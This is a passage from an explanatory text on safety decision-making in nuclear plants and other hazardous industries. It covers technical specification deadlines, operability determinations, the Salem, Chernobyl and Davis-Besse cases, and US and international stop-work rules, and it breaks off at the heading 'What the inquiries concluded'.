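For example, a plant might have two emergency pumps, A and B, and a 7-day limit on running with one broken. Pump A fails on day 0, so the crew has until day 7 to repair it. On day 5, pump B also fails. The specifications list no action for two broken pumps, so clause 3.0.3 applies and the crew starts to shut down the plant. If they repair B two hours later, they can stop the shutdown, but the deadline for repairing A is still day 7.

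If they repair A instead, B is still broken, and the NRC's text extends the deadline to 7 days after B failed or 8 days after A failed, whichever comes first. In this case the crew has until day 8. Without the 8-day limit, pumps could fail one after another and leave a plant without a backup for weeks while it met every deadline.

A similar loophole exists when a plant has two separate systems under the same limit. A crew could in theory run the plant indefinitely without ever having both working, by repairing one just as the other fails. The text covers this case and requires plants to set their own cap on the total time they can run this way.

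Some plants may calculate a longer deadline from the risk. Under industry guidance that the NRC has accepted, engineers use a computer model of the plant to estimate how much more likely core damage is while the equipment is out of service. The extra risk must not add up to more than about 1 in 100,000:

longest time = 10^(−5) / (core damage frequency with the equipment out − normal frequency)

If a broken pump adds 2 × 10^(−4) to the yearly frequency of core damage, the calculated time limit is 0.05 years, or about 18 days. If another failure raised that extra frequency tenfold, the limit would drop to less than two days. The NRC's text caps the limit at 30 days. After an unplanned failure, engineers must redo the calculation within 12 hours, or within the equipment's original time limit if that is shorter.

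This is more refined than a fixed 7-day limit, but it works only if someone knows what has failed. The model can represent a pump that has stopped. If a pump still works but vibrates for reasons nobody can find, engineers have no reliable number to enter. The fixed clocks have much the same weakness, since they start only when the plant is outside a limit.

### Deciding whether equipment still counts as working

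Under the NRC's text, the clock normally starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant doesn't meet a limit, not when a pump breaks. That is often easy to determine, because the pump won't run. If the pump runs but has a small crack in its casing, a designated senior reactor operator on the shift has to decide whether it could still do its job in an accident. This decision is called an operability determination.

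Equipment is operable if it can perform its safety function and if the power, cooling and controls it depends on can perform theirs. The standard in NRC guidance is a reasonable expectation that the equipment would work, which is less than certainty. The operator usually makes a first judgment on the available information, and engineers follow with calculations or tests. If that expectation is lost at any point, the operator declares the equipment inoperable and the time limit for the required action begins.

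Lochbaum (2013), in *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)*, uses two cases to show when a reactor can keep running and when it should shut down. Lochbaum was a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has often criticized the industry. In the first case, staff discover that they missed a six-monthly test of some safety equipment, which they can't do while the reactor is running. He considers it justified to keep running if the equipment has always passed by a wide margin and there's no reason to think it has changed. The NRC's standard text similarly allows a delay of up to 24 hours or the normal interval between tests, whichever is longer, if staff reasonably expect the equipment to pass. It requires a risk evaluation if the delay exceeds 24 hours.

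In the other case, the cooling system for an emergency generator's room is impaired. Workers test it in January, when it is 18°F outside and the generator is off, and it passes by keeping the room a degree or two below the limit. But in an accident in August, the generator would be running and heating the room, and the air outside could be 80 degrees warmer. Lochbaum concludes that the test doesn't justify running the reactor, because it was much easier than the conditions the system has to handle.

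The same reasoning applies well beyond nuclear plants. A good test result supports continuing only if the test was at least as demanding as the situation people are worried about.

Commercial pressure can influence operability decisions without anyone breaking a rule. Declaring a pump inoperable may lead to a million-dollar shutdown, while finding a reasonable expectation that it will work takes only some engineering time. "Reasonable expectation" is also a looser standard than INPO's requirement to show that an action is safe. Some looseness is unavoidable, because a plant couldn't run if every scratch on a pipe needed a full proof, but it can shift the burden of proof back toward the person who wants to stop.

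NRC inspectors review these determinations, especially those that let a reactor keep running. Lochbaum describes two that they overturned. At Oconee, a plant with three reactors in South Carolina, they found that the owner's determination about a problem on one reactor was wrong and that the other two had the same problem. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, the owner's determination hadn't covered every situation, and the inspectors' questions led to a recall of a defective part that other plants were using.

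### Departing from the license in an emergency

License limits are predictions about what will be safe, so following one in an unforeseen accident could make things worse. After Three Mile Island, the NRC added 10 CFR 50.54(x), which lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from its license or technical specifications in an emergency. The action must be needed immediately to protect public health and safety, and there must be no obvious way to get adequate or equivalent protection within the license.

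Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure from the license before anyone acts. The plant manager and the NRC don't have to agree, though the plant must notify the NRC within an hour. If the only working source of cooling water for the core runs through a line that the license requires to stay shut, the senior operator on duty can order the crew to open it.

The provision gives operators a great deal of freedom to protect the public, but they can't use it to avoid an inconvenient shutdown. An owner who thinks a license deadline would force an unnecessary shutdown has to ask the NRC, whose staff can agree not to enforce the deadline for a short time. Staying on line therefore requires a higher level of approval than taking emergency action. Owners can still persuade the NRC, as at Davis-Besse, where it accepted a later inspection date than it had first proposed.

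### When no rule applies

Operators sometimes see something slowly getting worse when no trip value is near, no procedure fits and the equipment still counts as operable. The safety researcher Jan Hayes studied how experienced managers deal with such situations at a nuclear power station, a chemical plant and an air traffic control organization, mainly by interviewing them about decisions they had made.

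The nuclear site had two reactors, with a combined capacity of almost 1,000 megawatts, and about 650 staff, around 170 of them in operations. Hayes's *At the Nuclear Power Station* describes a two-stage process that shift managers followed when an anomaly was developing. They first made sure they were complying with the station's operating instructions. If the instructions didn't settle the matter, they "put a line in the sand," meaning they chose a point at which they would act and held to it.

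Suppose a bearing on a large pump normally runs at 60°C and has an alarm at 90°C. Over two days it has crept up to 70°C, and nobody knows why. The shift manager might decide to take the pump out of service if the bearing reaches 75°C, or if the engineers have no explanation by six that evening. Both limits are stricter than the rules require. Their exact values matter less than choosing them before the bearing gets that hot.

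Choosing a limit in advance, like writing down the expected result before a test, protects people from their own later reasoning. Without a limit, a manager watching the temperature rise from 70°C has no more reason to stop at 71°C than at 72°C. This is how the space shuttle's engineers came to accept more and more erosion of the booster seals. If the limit is 75°C, anyone who wants to continue past it has to argue openly for raising it. The NRC's examples include a formal version of this practice, in which leaders announce the expected outcome, possible problems and criteria for aborting before an important operation begins.

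Hayes found that the shift managers shared a strong norm about how to make these decisions. She also found that the station's thorough system for reporting and learning from incidents was largely irrelevant to those decisions. This is awkward for the industry, since INPO puts a lot of weight on learning from operating experience. The managers weren't consulting the reports when they had to decide, though the reports may still matter indirectly by shaping the instructions and training that managers rely on.

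The study can't show that fixing a stopping point in advance makes a plant safer. It describes one nuclear station, and people interviewed about past decisions tend to remember the sensible ones. Hayes had no comparison group of managers who decided case by case, and serious accidents are too rare for such a comparison anyway. Her work is better evidence that skilled operators use this method than that it works, though it fits the accidents described earlier, where nobody had fixed a stopping point.

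### Salem, 1994

The operators at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey had no such line on April 7, 1994. The plant takes water from the Delaware River to cool its condenser, which turns steam from the turbine back into water. In spring the river carries large amounts of marsh grass. That morning the grass clogged the intake screens, and the pumps supplying the condenser began to shut down one after another.

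Losing these pumps doesn't directly threaten the reactor, since it has other ways to remove its heat. But without them the condenser can't take the turbine's steam, and the turbine has to stop. The reactor was at about 73 percent of full power. The crew could have tripped it and dealt with the grass afterward. Instead they cut power rapidly, hoping to keep the reactor running at a low level while their colleagues restored the pumps.

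The operators were now changing the reactor's power quickly while much of their attention was on the river intake. Power fell too far for the amount of heat the plant was drawing off, and the coolant dropped below 541°F, the lowest temperature at which the license allowed the reactor to run. An operator withdrew control rods to warm the coolant. Power jumped from about 7 percent to 25 percent, and at 10:47 a.m. the automatic system tripped the reactor.

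The trip caused a brief pressure pulse in the steam pipes, which produced a false sign of a steam leak. That false sign and the low coolant temperature made one of the plant's two protection channels start emergency water injection, while the other didn't respond. The extra water filled the pressurizer, the condition that the operators at Three Mile Island had worked hard to avoid. Relief valves opened and closed hundreds of times to limit the pressure. Later a steam valve opened and cooled the reactor further, which lowered the pressure and started emergency injection again. The crew needed hours to return the plant to a normal shutdown condition.

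The fuel was undamaged and there was no abnormal release of radiation. NRC inspectors concluded that operator errors had complicated the event, and that managers had made the operators' work harder by allowing equipment problems to continue. One bad decision doesn't explain the whole event, because the crew was trying to keep the plant running with equipment that they and their managers already knew was troublesome.

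INPO responded by sending its member plants Significant Operating Experience Report 94-1, whose title lists "nonconservative decisions" ahead of the equipment problems. No single step the crew took before withdrawing the rods was obviously reckless, and reducing power when the condenser loses cooling is normal practice. But the crew had not decided in advance when to give up and trip the reactor. If they had agreed at the start to do so when, say, half the pumps had stopped, the plant would probably have had an ordinary trip from a stable condition.

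### Who holds the authority

At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators also tried to keep a reactor running to finish something, in their case an electrical test. The test procedure called for 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. The reactor's power dropped too low during preparations, and the crew could raise it only to about 200 megawatts, with most of the control rods withdrawn, but they went ahead with the test. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, was directing it in the control room, above the shift supervisor who was formally running the reactor. The plan had come from electrical specialists, and the IAEA's 1986 report found that staff had authorized it without the required approval of the plant's safety group.

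INSAG concluded in that report that it was vital to give a senior member of the plant's operations staff "complete authority and responsibility for the safety of the plant". It considered properly reviewed procedures and a "nuclear safety culture" equally important. The aim was to let the person responsible for the reactor refuse a test, whoever had asked for it.

The Soviet account presented in 1986 blamed the operators almost entirely. INSAG later changed its mind about much of the accident, and its revised report, published by the IAEA, gave more weight to the reactor's design and the weakness of Soviet regulation. INSAG accepted that some of the actions it had called violations broke no rule. It still criticized the crew, who "did not stop and think" when they couldn't reach the planned power and instead altered the test on the spot. Some of the operators' defenders had argued that nothing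 in the normal procedures forbade running at 200 megawatts. INSAG replied that when a test can't proceed as planned, staff should stop it and review any change before going on, a position close to INPO's later preference for prudent choices over allowable ones.

The revision left the finding about authority intact, but it showed that authority to shut down isn't enough if shutting down can itself be dangerous. Because of a flaw in the design of the control rods, inserting them from the fully withdrawn position briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. According to the IAEA's report, this was probably a decisive factor in the explosion at Chernobyl, so pressing the shutdown button may have helped to destroy the reactor. Staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had discovered the effect in 1983, but the designers didn't correct it and nobody made sure that operators elsewhere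 understood it. Operators can be told to shut down when in doubt only if engineers have checked that shutting down is safe from every condition the plant can get into, including ones it shouldn't be in.

American plants give the shift on duty the authority to shut down the reactor. Under the standard technical specifications, the shift supervisor is responsible for command of the control room. If the supervisor leaves the control room while the reactor is running, a designated person with an active senior operator's license must take over.

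## How stop-work authority is written into law and site procedure

A nuclear shift supervisor who decides to shut down a reactor has a license and years of training. Stop-work rules give a similar power to people who may have arrived on site that morning, so the drafters have to decide what entitles a worker to stop a job, who has to obey, and who can restart it. The answers vary by industry, so a worker who sees something odd but can't say that it's dangerous has good grounds to stop under some rules and weak grounds under others.

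### The US offshore rule

The offshore rule on stop-work authority is in sections 250.1930 to 250.1933 of the federal regulations. These sections took effect on June 4, 2013, according to Reuters Events' *Personnel to get stop-work authority under strengthened SEMS II*. The offshore regulator, BSEE, changed other parts of the same chapter in 2026 but left these unchanged. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* requires the company operating the facility to have a safety program that gives workers the power to stop work. Workers therefore get their authority through the company's program, and BSEE enforces the requirement against the company.

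#### Who may stop work, and when

The program must give "all personnel" the responsibility and authority to stop work or decline a task. "Personnel" means the operator's employees and contracted workers. This definition does not exempt cooks and cleaners, although the chapter's rules on vetting contractors do.

Workers may use stop-work authority when there is "imminent risk or danger," meaning any condition, activity or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The harm doesn't have to be close in time, so a worker offshore can stop a job over a corroded pipe that might hold for another month. The regulator's 2011 proposal did require the harm to be close in time. Crowell & Moring's *BOEMRE Proposes Additional SEMS Program Requirements* (2011) summarized the proposal as covering death or serious harm that could occur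 immediately, or before enforcement procedures could remove the danger, which closely follows the wording of the federal workplace-safety law of 1970.

The worker still has to connect the condition to the harm. On the *Deepwater Horizon*, 1,400 psi on the drill pipe meant that the cement had not sealed the well, and an unsealed well can be expected to kill people. If the rule had existed in 2010, anyone who understood the reading could have used it to stop work. Someone who only found the reading strange, and had heard an experienced supervisor explain it as a bladder effect, would have had a much weaker case, because the right to stop would have depended on the same diagnosis that the crew got wrong.

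The rule is also unclear about whether it covers a worker who reasonably but mistakenly believes there is a danger, because it grants the authority when a danger "exists." The clause on restarting suggests that the drafters expected such cases, because it allows work to resume if the danger "does not exist or no longer exists." A company can remove the doubt by writing protection for good-faith mistakes into its own procedure.

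#### Protection from reprisal

Workers must be able to stop a job "without fear of reprisal." If a company punishes a worker for doing so, BSEE can cite it for noncompliance, fine it, or start proceedings to disqualify it as an operator. These sections don't provide for reinstatement or back pay, so a contractor whom the company leaves off the next crew in retaliation would have to seek a remedy under other law.

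#### Carrying out the stop

Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure the work stops safely and in an orderly way. Dividing the duties like this suits a rule that applies so widely, because a new deckhand may be right that a lift is dangerous without knowing how to put the load down.

#### Who may order a resumption

One person on the facility has ultimate work authority, meaning the final say over its activities and operations. Work may resume when that person determines that there is no imminent danger, and the decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable. The rule doesn't require the worker who called the stop to agree, and it doesn't specify what evidence the decision needs.

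If several facilities work together, such as a drilling rig attached to a production platform, one person must hold ultimate work authority over the whole operation. Everyone must know who that is at all times, including when the role passes to someone else. On the *Deepwater Horizon*, the installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, and the captain was to take over in an emergency. Coast Guard investigators found that this arrangement caused confusion after the explosions, when the captain asked the manager for permission to disconnect from the well.

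In an offshore emergency, the person with ultimate work authority may take whatever action they judge most effective. Nuclear operators may similarly depart from their license, but the offshore power belongs to a named individual and covers harm to the environment as well as to people.

#### Training, participation and reports

New personnel must learn the stop-work procedure at orientation, and it must be reviewed at every safety meeting. The procedure must also appear in each job safety analysis, a written breakdown of a task into steps, hazards and precautions. The crew's immediate supervisor prepares the analysis, everyone on the job signs it, and the person in charge of the facility approves it before work starts. For recurring jobs, the person in charge may decide that a new analysis isn't needed if the people, equipment, procedures and conditions haven't changed. Routine work, where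 crews are most likely to stop noticing warning signs, can therefore go ahead without this reminder that they may stop the job.

In 2011 the regulator estimated that the whole proposal, which also included independent audits, would cost operators about $26.9 million a year, including $11.7 million for training. It called these costs very minor compared with those of a major accident.

Managers must also consult employees about the safety program and let them see the parts relevant to their jobs. The proposal would have given every employee and contractor access to the program. Companies must also have a procedure for reporting unsafe working conditions and post a notice explaining how to use it. A worker can use this procedure when a condition seems unsafe but the case for stopping is weak, though the work may continue in the meantime.

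### From the stop to the lesson

A stop on site usually has seven steps. Suppose a contractor hears gas escaping while loosening the bolts on a pipe joint that should be empty.

1. Stop. The contractor tells the crew to stop, and they put down their tools.
2. Make safe. The supervisor has them retighten the bolts and moves everyone back.
3. Notify. The supervisor calls the person with ultimate work authority and warns other crews working on the same line.
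4. Investigate. Technicians find that a valve meant to isolate the pipe is leaking.
5. Correct. They close a second valve upstream, vent the gas and confirm that the pressure is zero.
6. Resume. The person with ultimate work authority decides that the danger has gone and writes down the decision.
7. Share the lesson. The company warns its other platforms that this type of valve can leak.

The offshore rule covers most of the steps on this list, but in different sections. Its recordkeeping requirements vary from step to step.

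| Step | What the offshore rule requires on record |
|---|---|
| Stop | No record of the stop itself; the signed job safety analysis already exists |
| Make safe | No specific record |
| Notify | No specific record |
| Investigate | For serious or potentially serious incidents: what happened, what contributed, what should change |
| Correct | The company's response to each finding; for a change to equipment or procedures, its technical basis, its effects on safety and its approval |
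| Resume | The written decision to restart |
| Share | Findings kept for the next hazard analysis or audit; conclusions sent to similar facilities |

The company must keep job safety analyses, change records and stop-work training records for two years. BSEE can therefore check whether everyone on a platform attended the training more easily than how often anyone used stop-work authority.

The duty to investigate has a similar gap. It applies to incidents that had serious consequences and to those that the facility's managers or BSEE decide could have had them. If the contractor stops in time and nobody is hurt, the managers may see only a short delay and not investigate, so nobody learns about the valve.

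A site can fill both gaps by keeping its own log of stops. For an unexplained reading, a useful entry would give the time, what the worker saw and had expected to see, and any cause confirmed later. If the cause is blank, whoever approves the restart will at least know that no cause has been confirmed.

### Rules for other workplaces

#### Energy Department sites

The Department of Energy's *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations, distinguishes refusing a task from stopping work. Workers may refuse a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious harm to themselves and that there isn't time to get the hazard fixed through normal channels.

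In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a Labor Department regulation that protects American workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no safer alternative. The case involved two maintenance workers who had refused to go out on a suspended wire screen from which a colleague had recently fallen to his death.

The power to stop work goes further, because workers may use it when they discover that employees are exposed to "imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards." The danger need not be imminent or threaten the workers who stop the job. The rule doesn't define "other serious hazards." Workers must use the power in a "justifiable and responsible manner" and follow their employer's approved procedures. An employer might read these conditions as a warning against stopping work on a hunch.

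Another clause, on the procedures contractors must set up, is narrower. It lets workers stop work, as well as refuse it, only if they believe there isn't enough time for normal reporting. A contractor that copied only that clause into its procedure would give workers less than the list of rights does.

Many workers will know the rule mainly from a poster that contractors must display. The Department of Energy's *Job safety and health* (2024) tells workers that they may stop work in "imminently dangerous conditions" but leaves out the other serious hazards. It describes the right to refuse a task more broadly than the rule does, because it mentions only a belief in imminent risk and leaves out the condition about time. A worker who relied on the poster could hesitate to stop work when the rule would allow it, or refuse a task when the rule might not allow refusal.

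The rule doesn't specify who may lift a stop, so that depends on each contractor's procedures, which the department's local office reviews. The rule also excludes radiological hazards to the extent that other regulations cover them. The secretary of energy has broader power than the workers do and can order a contractor to stop work over a situation that only "potentially violates" the rule. The order takes effect immediately, even if the contractor challenges it.

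#### Cranes on construction sites

*Authority to stop operation* (2011), a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that crane operators with "a concern as to safety" be able to stop the crane and refuse loads until a qualified person decides that safety is "assured."

OSHA (2010), the federal workplace-safety agency that issued the rule, explains its terms. A concern is a good-faith belief that safety may be in jeopardy. Safety is assured when the qualified person has assessed the operator's concern and found either that there is no hazard or that the hazard has been fixed. A qualified person has shown the ability to solve such problems through a degree, professional standing, or extensive training and experience.

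Industry commenters objected that the wording was vague and that operators could abuse it, and they wanted to limit the power to possible violations of the crane regulations. One also argued, citing *Whirlpool*, that OSHA had no legal authority to grant such a power. OSHA disagreed on both points and gave three reasons for refusing the narrower wording. The regulations might not cover every hazard. An operator who wasn't sure whether a problem fell under one of the provisions might hesitate when they should stop. And the qualified person should decide whether the lift is safe without first having to settle which provision applies.

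Unexplained behavior raises the same difficulties. Nobody can list it in advance, and the person who sees it usually can't categorize it.

The rule has a weakness in how a stop ends, because the definition of a qualified person doesn't require independence from the employer. A commenter warned that employers would press the qualified person to approve the lift. The committee that negotiated the rule had found that some employers pushed operators into unsafe lifts, and called this a significant problem in the industry. OSHA replied that the commenter hadn't suggested any further measures and that it knew of none.

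Other workers on a construction site have less authority over the crane, but anyone who becomes aware of a safety problem may give an emergency stop signal, which the operator must obey. If the operator stops because of a problem they need to discuss with the signal person, who directs the load from the ground, both must agree that it has been resolved before the lift continues. Unusually for a stop-work rule, this gives the person who stopped the work a say in restarting it.

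#### California refineries

California adopted its own refinery rule in 2017, after the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery (CalChamber Alert, *Oil Refineries Focus of New Process Safety Management Regulation*, 2017). The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* divides stop-work authority into three parts.

Employees, including those of contractors, may refuse any task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. They may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit partly or completely shut it down because of a process safety hazard. The operator in charge, who must have completed the refinery's training, may order that shutdown. A process safety hazard is one that could cause a major incident, death or serious physical harm, even if the harm isn't imminent.

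This division matters more at refineries than on construction sites because a bad shutdown can itself release flammable material. The rule therefore leaves the decision to someone who knows how to shut down safely. The operating procedures must also list the conditions that call for an emergency shutdown and explain how to start up again afterward.

Employers have to document shutdowns and recommendations to shut down, including recommendations the operator rejects. If a worker warns about a strange vibration and the operator keeps the unit running, there should be a record of the warning. The documentation requirement doesn't cover refusals to perform a task. Employees can also report hazards anonymously, and the employer must answer written reports in writing within 30 days.

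The refinery must start an investigation within 48 hours of an incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a major fire, explosion or release, and must normally report within 90 days. SB 966, a bill before the California Legislature in its 2025–26 session, would require the same three powers by April 1, 2027.

#### The international right to leave

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted its Occupational Safety and Health Convention, No. 155, in 1981. The United States has not ratified it. Under Article 13, countries must protect workers from undue consequences for leaving a work situation that they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Under Article 19, workers must report the situation to their supervisor at once, and the employer can't make them return while the danger continues.

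The convention protects workers who leave, but it doesn't give them the authority to stop the job. For example, a welder can walk out of a tank that smells of gas while the rest of the crew keeps working.

### Who holds the power, what triggers it and who may lift it

| Rule | Who holds the power | What triggers it | Who may lift the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore (30 CFR 250.1930) | Everyone, including contractors | A condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | The person with ultimate work authority |
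| Energy Department sites (10 CFR 851.20) | Any contractor's worker | Employees exposed to imminent danger or another serious hazard | Nobody named; depends on the contractor's procedures |
| Construction cranes (29 CFR 1926.1418) | The crane operator | A good-faith concern about safety | A qualified person |
| California refineries: refusing a task (8 CCR 5189.1) | Any employee, including contractors' | A task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm | Nobody named in the stop-work clause |
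| California refineries: shutting down a unit (8 CCR 5189.1) | The operator in charge; any employee may recommend it | A hazard with the potential for a major incident, death or serious physical harm | Nobody named in the stop-work clause |
| ILO Convention 155 | Any worker, who may leave | Reasonable belief in imminent and serious danger to life or health | Nobody named; the employer can't order a return while the danger continues |

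Most of these rules require the worker to identify a danger. Only the crane rule starts from the worker's doubt.

#### One lift under each rule

Suppose a crane is lifting a concrete wall panel. The drawings list the panel's weight as 8 tons, but as it leaves the ground the crane's load indicator shows 9.2. The crane can lift 14 tons at that reach, so it isn't overloaded, and nobody is standing under the panel. The panel may be thicker than the drawings show, or the indicator may be wrong. The crew chose slings and lifting anchors for 8 tons, and nobody knows yet whether the difference matters.

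Under the crane rule, the operator can lower the panel and refuse to lift it again. The qualified person then has to assess what worried the operator, which is the extra 1.2 tons, so pointing out that the crane has plenty of spare capacity isn't enough. They might measure the panel's thickness or check the indicator against a known weight.

On an Energy Department site, the operator would have the same power, because the department applies the construction rules to its contractors. A rigger, who attaches the load, would have to rely on the general right to stop work. The rigger could argue that overloaded anchors are a serious hazard, but a supervisor could reply that no employee is exposed to it because everyone is standing clear.

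If the lift were on an offshore platform, the rigger would have to show that the mismatch could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously hurt someone. A rigger who knows that the anchors were chosen for 8 tons can make that argument, but a new worker who only notices that two numbers disagree would struggle to.

At a California refinery, the rigger could refuse to guide the panel because the task "could reasonably result" in serious harm, a test that is somewhat easier to meet. If the panel had to pass over pipes full of hot oil, the rigger could also recommend shutting down the unit below, and the operator in charge could do so without waiting to learn the panel's true weight. Shutting down a unit would not help if the panel passed only over empty ground.

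Under the ILO convention, a rigger who reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious can walk away, but the crane can keep lifting without them.

Suppose the operator then sets the panel down, lifts it again, and the indicator reads 8.1 tons. The crew now has less evidence of danger than before, but it also understands the crane less, because the indicator has given two different weights for the same panel. The crane operator can still refuse the load for that reason alone, while the rigger's case is now weaker under every other rule.

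#### Why most rules require a danger

There is a reasonable case for the narrower wording, because the offshore rule lets anyone on the platform stop any job, and everyone else must obey at once. If not understanding something were enough to justify a stop, a new worker could halt drilling over a noise that any experienced worker could explain. The crane rule lets the trained operator of one machine stop on a broader trigger, and a needless stop usually delays a single lift. California applies the same logic within one rule, letting everyone recommend a shutdown but only the operator in charge order one.

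That reasoning supports limits on who can shut down a whole facility over an unexplained reading. It is a weaker argument against letting anyone pause their own task over such a reading, or requiring a qualified person to examine it before work continues. These rules set minimums, which companies can exceed in their own procedures. The Energy Department's rule expressly allows contractors to take extra protective action, and an offshore operator could add the word "concern" from the crane rule to its stop-work procedure.

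## Weighing a needless stop against a missed danger

People deciding whether to stop work can mistakenly halt over something harmless or carry on into an accident. The crane rule has a broader trigger than the offshore rule, so it allows more needless stops. If people can put a number on the loss from each mistake, they can easily calculate how likely an accident must be before stopping is worthwhile.

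### The stopping threshold

Let p be the chance that an unexplained sign precedes an accident that stopping would prevent. Let L be the loss from that accident and C the cost of stopping. Over many such signs, carrying on costs p × L per sign on average, so stopping is worth its cost when:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose, for illustration, that a stop costs $2 million, roughly two days of lost output at a large nuclear plant, and the accident would cost $10 billion. The threshold for stopping is then a 1 in 5,000 chance of an accident. An operator who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 should stop, even though the sign will almost certainly turn out to be harmless.

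The table shows the cost of stopping for every sign, using the same figures.

| Share of signs that are real | Stops needed to avert one $10 billion loss | Cost of those stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $0.2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $2 billion |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | $20 billion |

If 1 in 1,000 of these signs is real, stopping every time saves five times what it costs, but 999 of every 1,000 stops will look like mistakes. A plant that saw one such sign a month would go about 83 years, on average, between real ones, so most of its staff would retire without seeing a stop that was needed.

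The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. The owner pays for the stop, but neighbors, insurers and the government share the cost of a major accident. If the owner would bear only $1 billion of the $10 billion, its own threshold is 1 in 500. Stopping for a sign that carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster is then worthwhile for the public but not for the owner.

### When stopping is dangerous

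A stop can also cause an accident. Reactor trips strain equipment, and at Salem the trip set off a chain of problems. Many accidents at refineries and chemical plants happen during startup or shutdown, when temperatures and pressures are changing and staff are doing tasks they rarely do. In 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped and the vapor exploded, killing 15 people.

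Let q be the chance that stopping and later restarting will cause an accident of the same size. The condition for stopping becomes:

p > C / L + q

If q is 1 in 10,000, the threshold in the example rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 3,300. If q is larger than p, people should not stop that way, however little it costs. They may still have a gentler option, such as a gradual shutdown instead of a trip.

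### Why nobody can estimate the chance well

Engineers can estimate p for a familiar fault by counting past cases. If 3 of 600 pumps with a certain kind of crack failed within a month, the chance is about 1 in 200. For an unexplained sign, engineers don't know which past cases to count, because that depends on the cause.

A crew may still be able to give a range for p. Suppose they think p is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, so they should stop. If they picked a figure from the middle of the range, such as 1 in 10,000, they would wrongly carry on. Uncertainty about p is therefore a reason to lean toward stopping, as long as the higher values are plausible. This works only if the crew's range allows for the real cause, and at Davis-Besse the regulator's estimate did not.

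### The Davis-Besse decision

In the spring of 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant found large cracks running around several nozzles, the tubes that pass through the steel head of the reactor vessel. If such a crack grows far enough, the pressure inside the vessel can eject the nozzle and leave a hole through which coolant escapes. That August, the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31, which required a shutdown, or explain why they could safely wait.

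FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to keep the reactor running until it refueled at the end of March 2002. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too, and its license allowed no such leakage. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. In late November FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor 7°F cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted and dropped the order. It later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

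#### The estimate

The NRC's calculation had four steps:

1. The chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious loss of coolant was about 1 in 50 per year.
2. If that happened, the chance of core damage was about 1 in 370.
3. Multiplying the two gave about 1 in 18,500 per year.
4. Over the seven weeks of delay, this came to about 7 in a million, which staff rounded down to 5 in a million, or 1 in 200,000.

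If core damage cost $10 billion, the expected loss from the delay was $50,000, less than the value of two hours of the plant's output at $40 a megawatt-hour. On these numbers, the delay was justified.

Three engineering professors who advised GAO found that NRC staff had first estimated the chance of nozzle failure at 3.4 percent a year, then lowered it to 2 percent with little explanation. Without that change and the rounding, the risk over seven weeks would have been about 1 in 84,000. That is still small, and what the estimate left out mattered far more.

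#### What it left out

The calculation covered only cracks running around a nozzle. It left out cracks running along one, which are less likely to eject it but can leak, and it left out corrosion. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid. NRC staff assumed that any leaking water would flash into steam and leave dry crystals, which don't corrode steel. But tests had shown that acid that stays wet can eat through about four inches of steel a year.

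The plant had shown signs of this. Boric acid had clogged its air monitors, rust particles had turned up in filters, and a Davis-Besse engineer had shown an NRC inspector a photograph of rust-colored streaks on the vessel head. The inspector didn't recognize what the streaks meant. FirstEnergy's risk analysis left out the four nozzles at the center of the head because an earlier study had found that they weren't susceptible to the dangerous kind of crack, but three of the four had cracked all the way through.

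The NRC also didn't calculate how far off its estimate might be. GAO's consultants thought the margin of error would have been large enough to make the estimate's value questionable.

In March 2002, three weeks after the shutdown, workers found the cavity in the vessel head. It was about the size of a pineapple, and the stainless steel liner beneath it was not designed to hold pressure.

#### How close it came

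Experts disagreed about how soon the liner would have burst. An internal NRC memo concluded that the cavity could have held twice the operating pressure of 2,185 psi and would not have ruptured for at least a year. Later, Oak Ridge National Laboratory cut a similar cavity into a spare vessel head and tested it twice. It burst at 2,700 psi in one test and at 2,000 psi in the other, which is below the operating pressure.

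Even the cavity's age is in dispute. GAO thought it had grown over several years. In 2007 the NRC learned of an analysis that FirstEnergy had commissioned for an insurance dispute, which concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. FirstEnergy stood to benefit from that conclusion, but if it's right, much of the damage might have occurred during the delay.

The NRC later estimated a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage during the year before the discovery. That estimate also includes the risk from defects in the plant's pumps and in a system for recirculating cooling water, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2001 estimate. If the risk had been even throughout the year, it would have been about 1 in 1,300 over seven weeks. That is well above the illustrative threshold of 1 in 5,000, so stopping is now the better choice under the same formula.

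#### What the inquiries concluded

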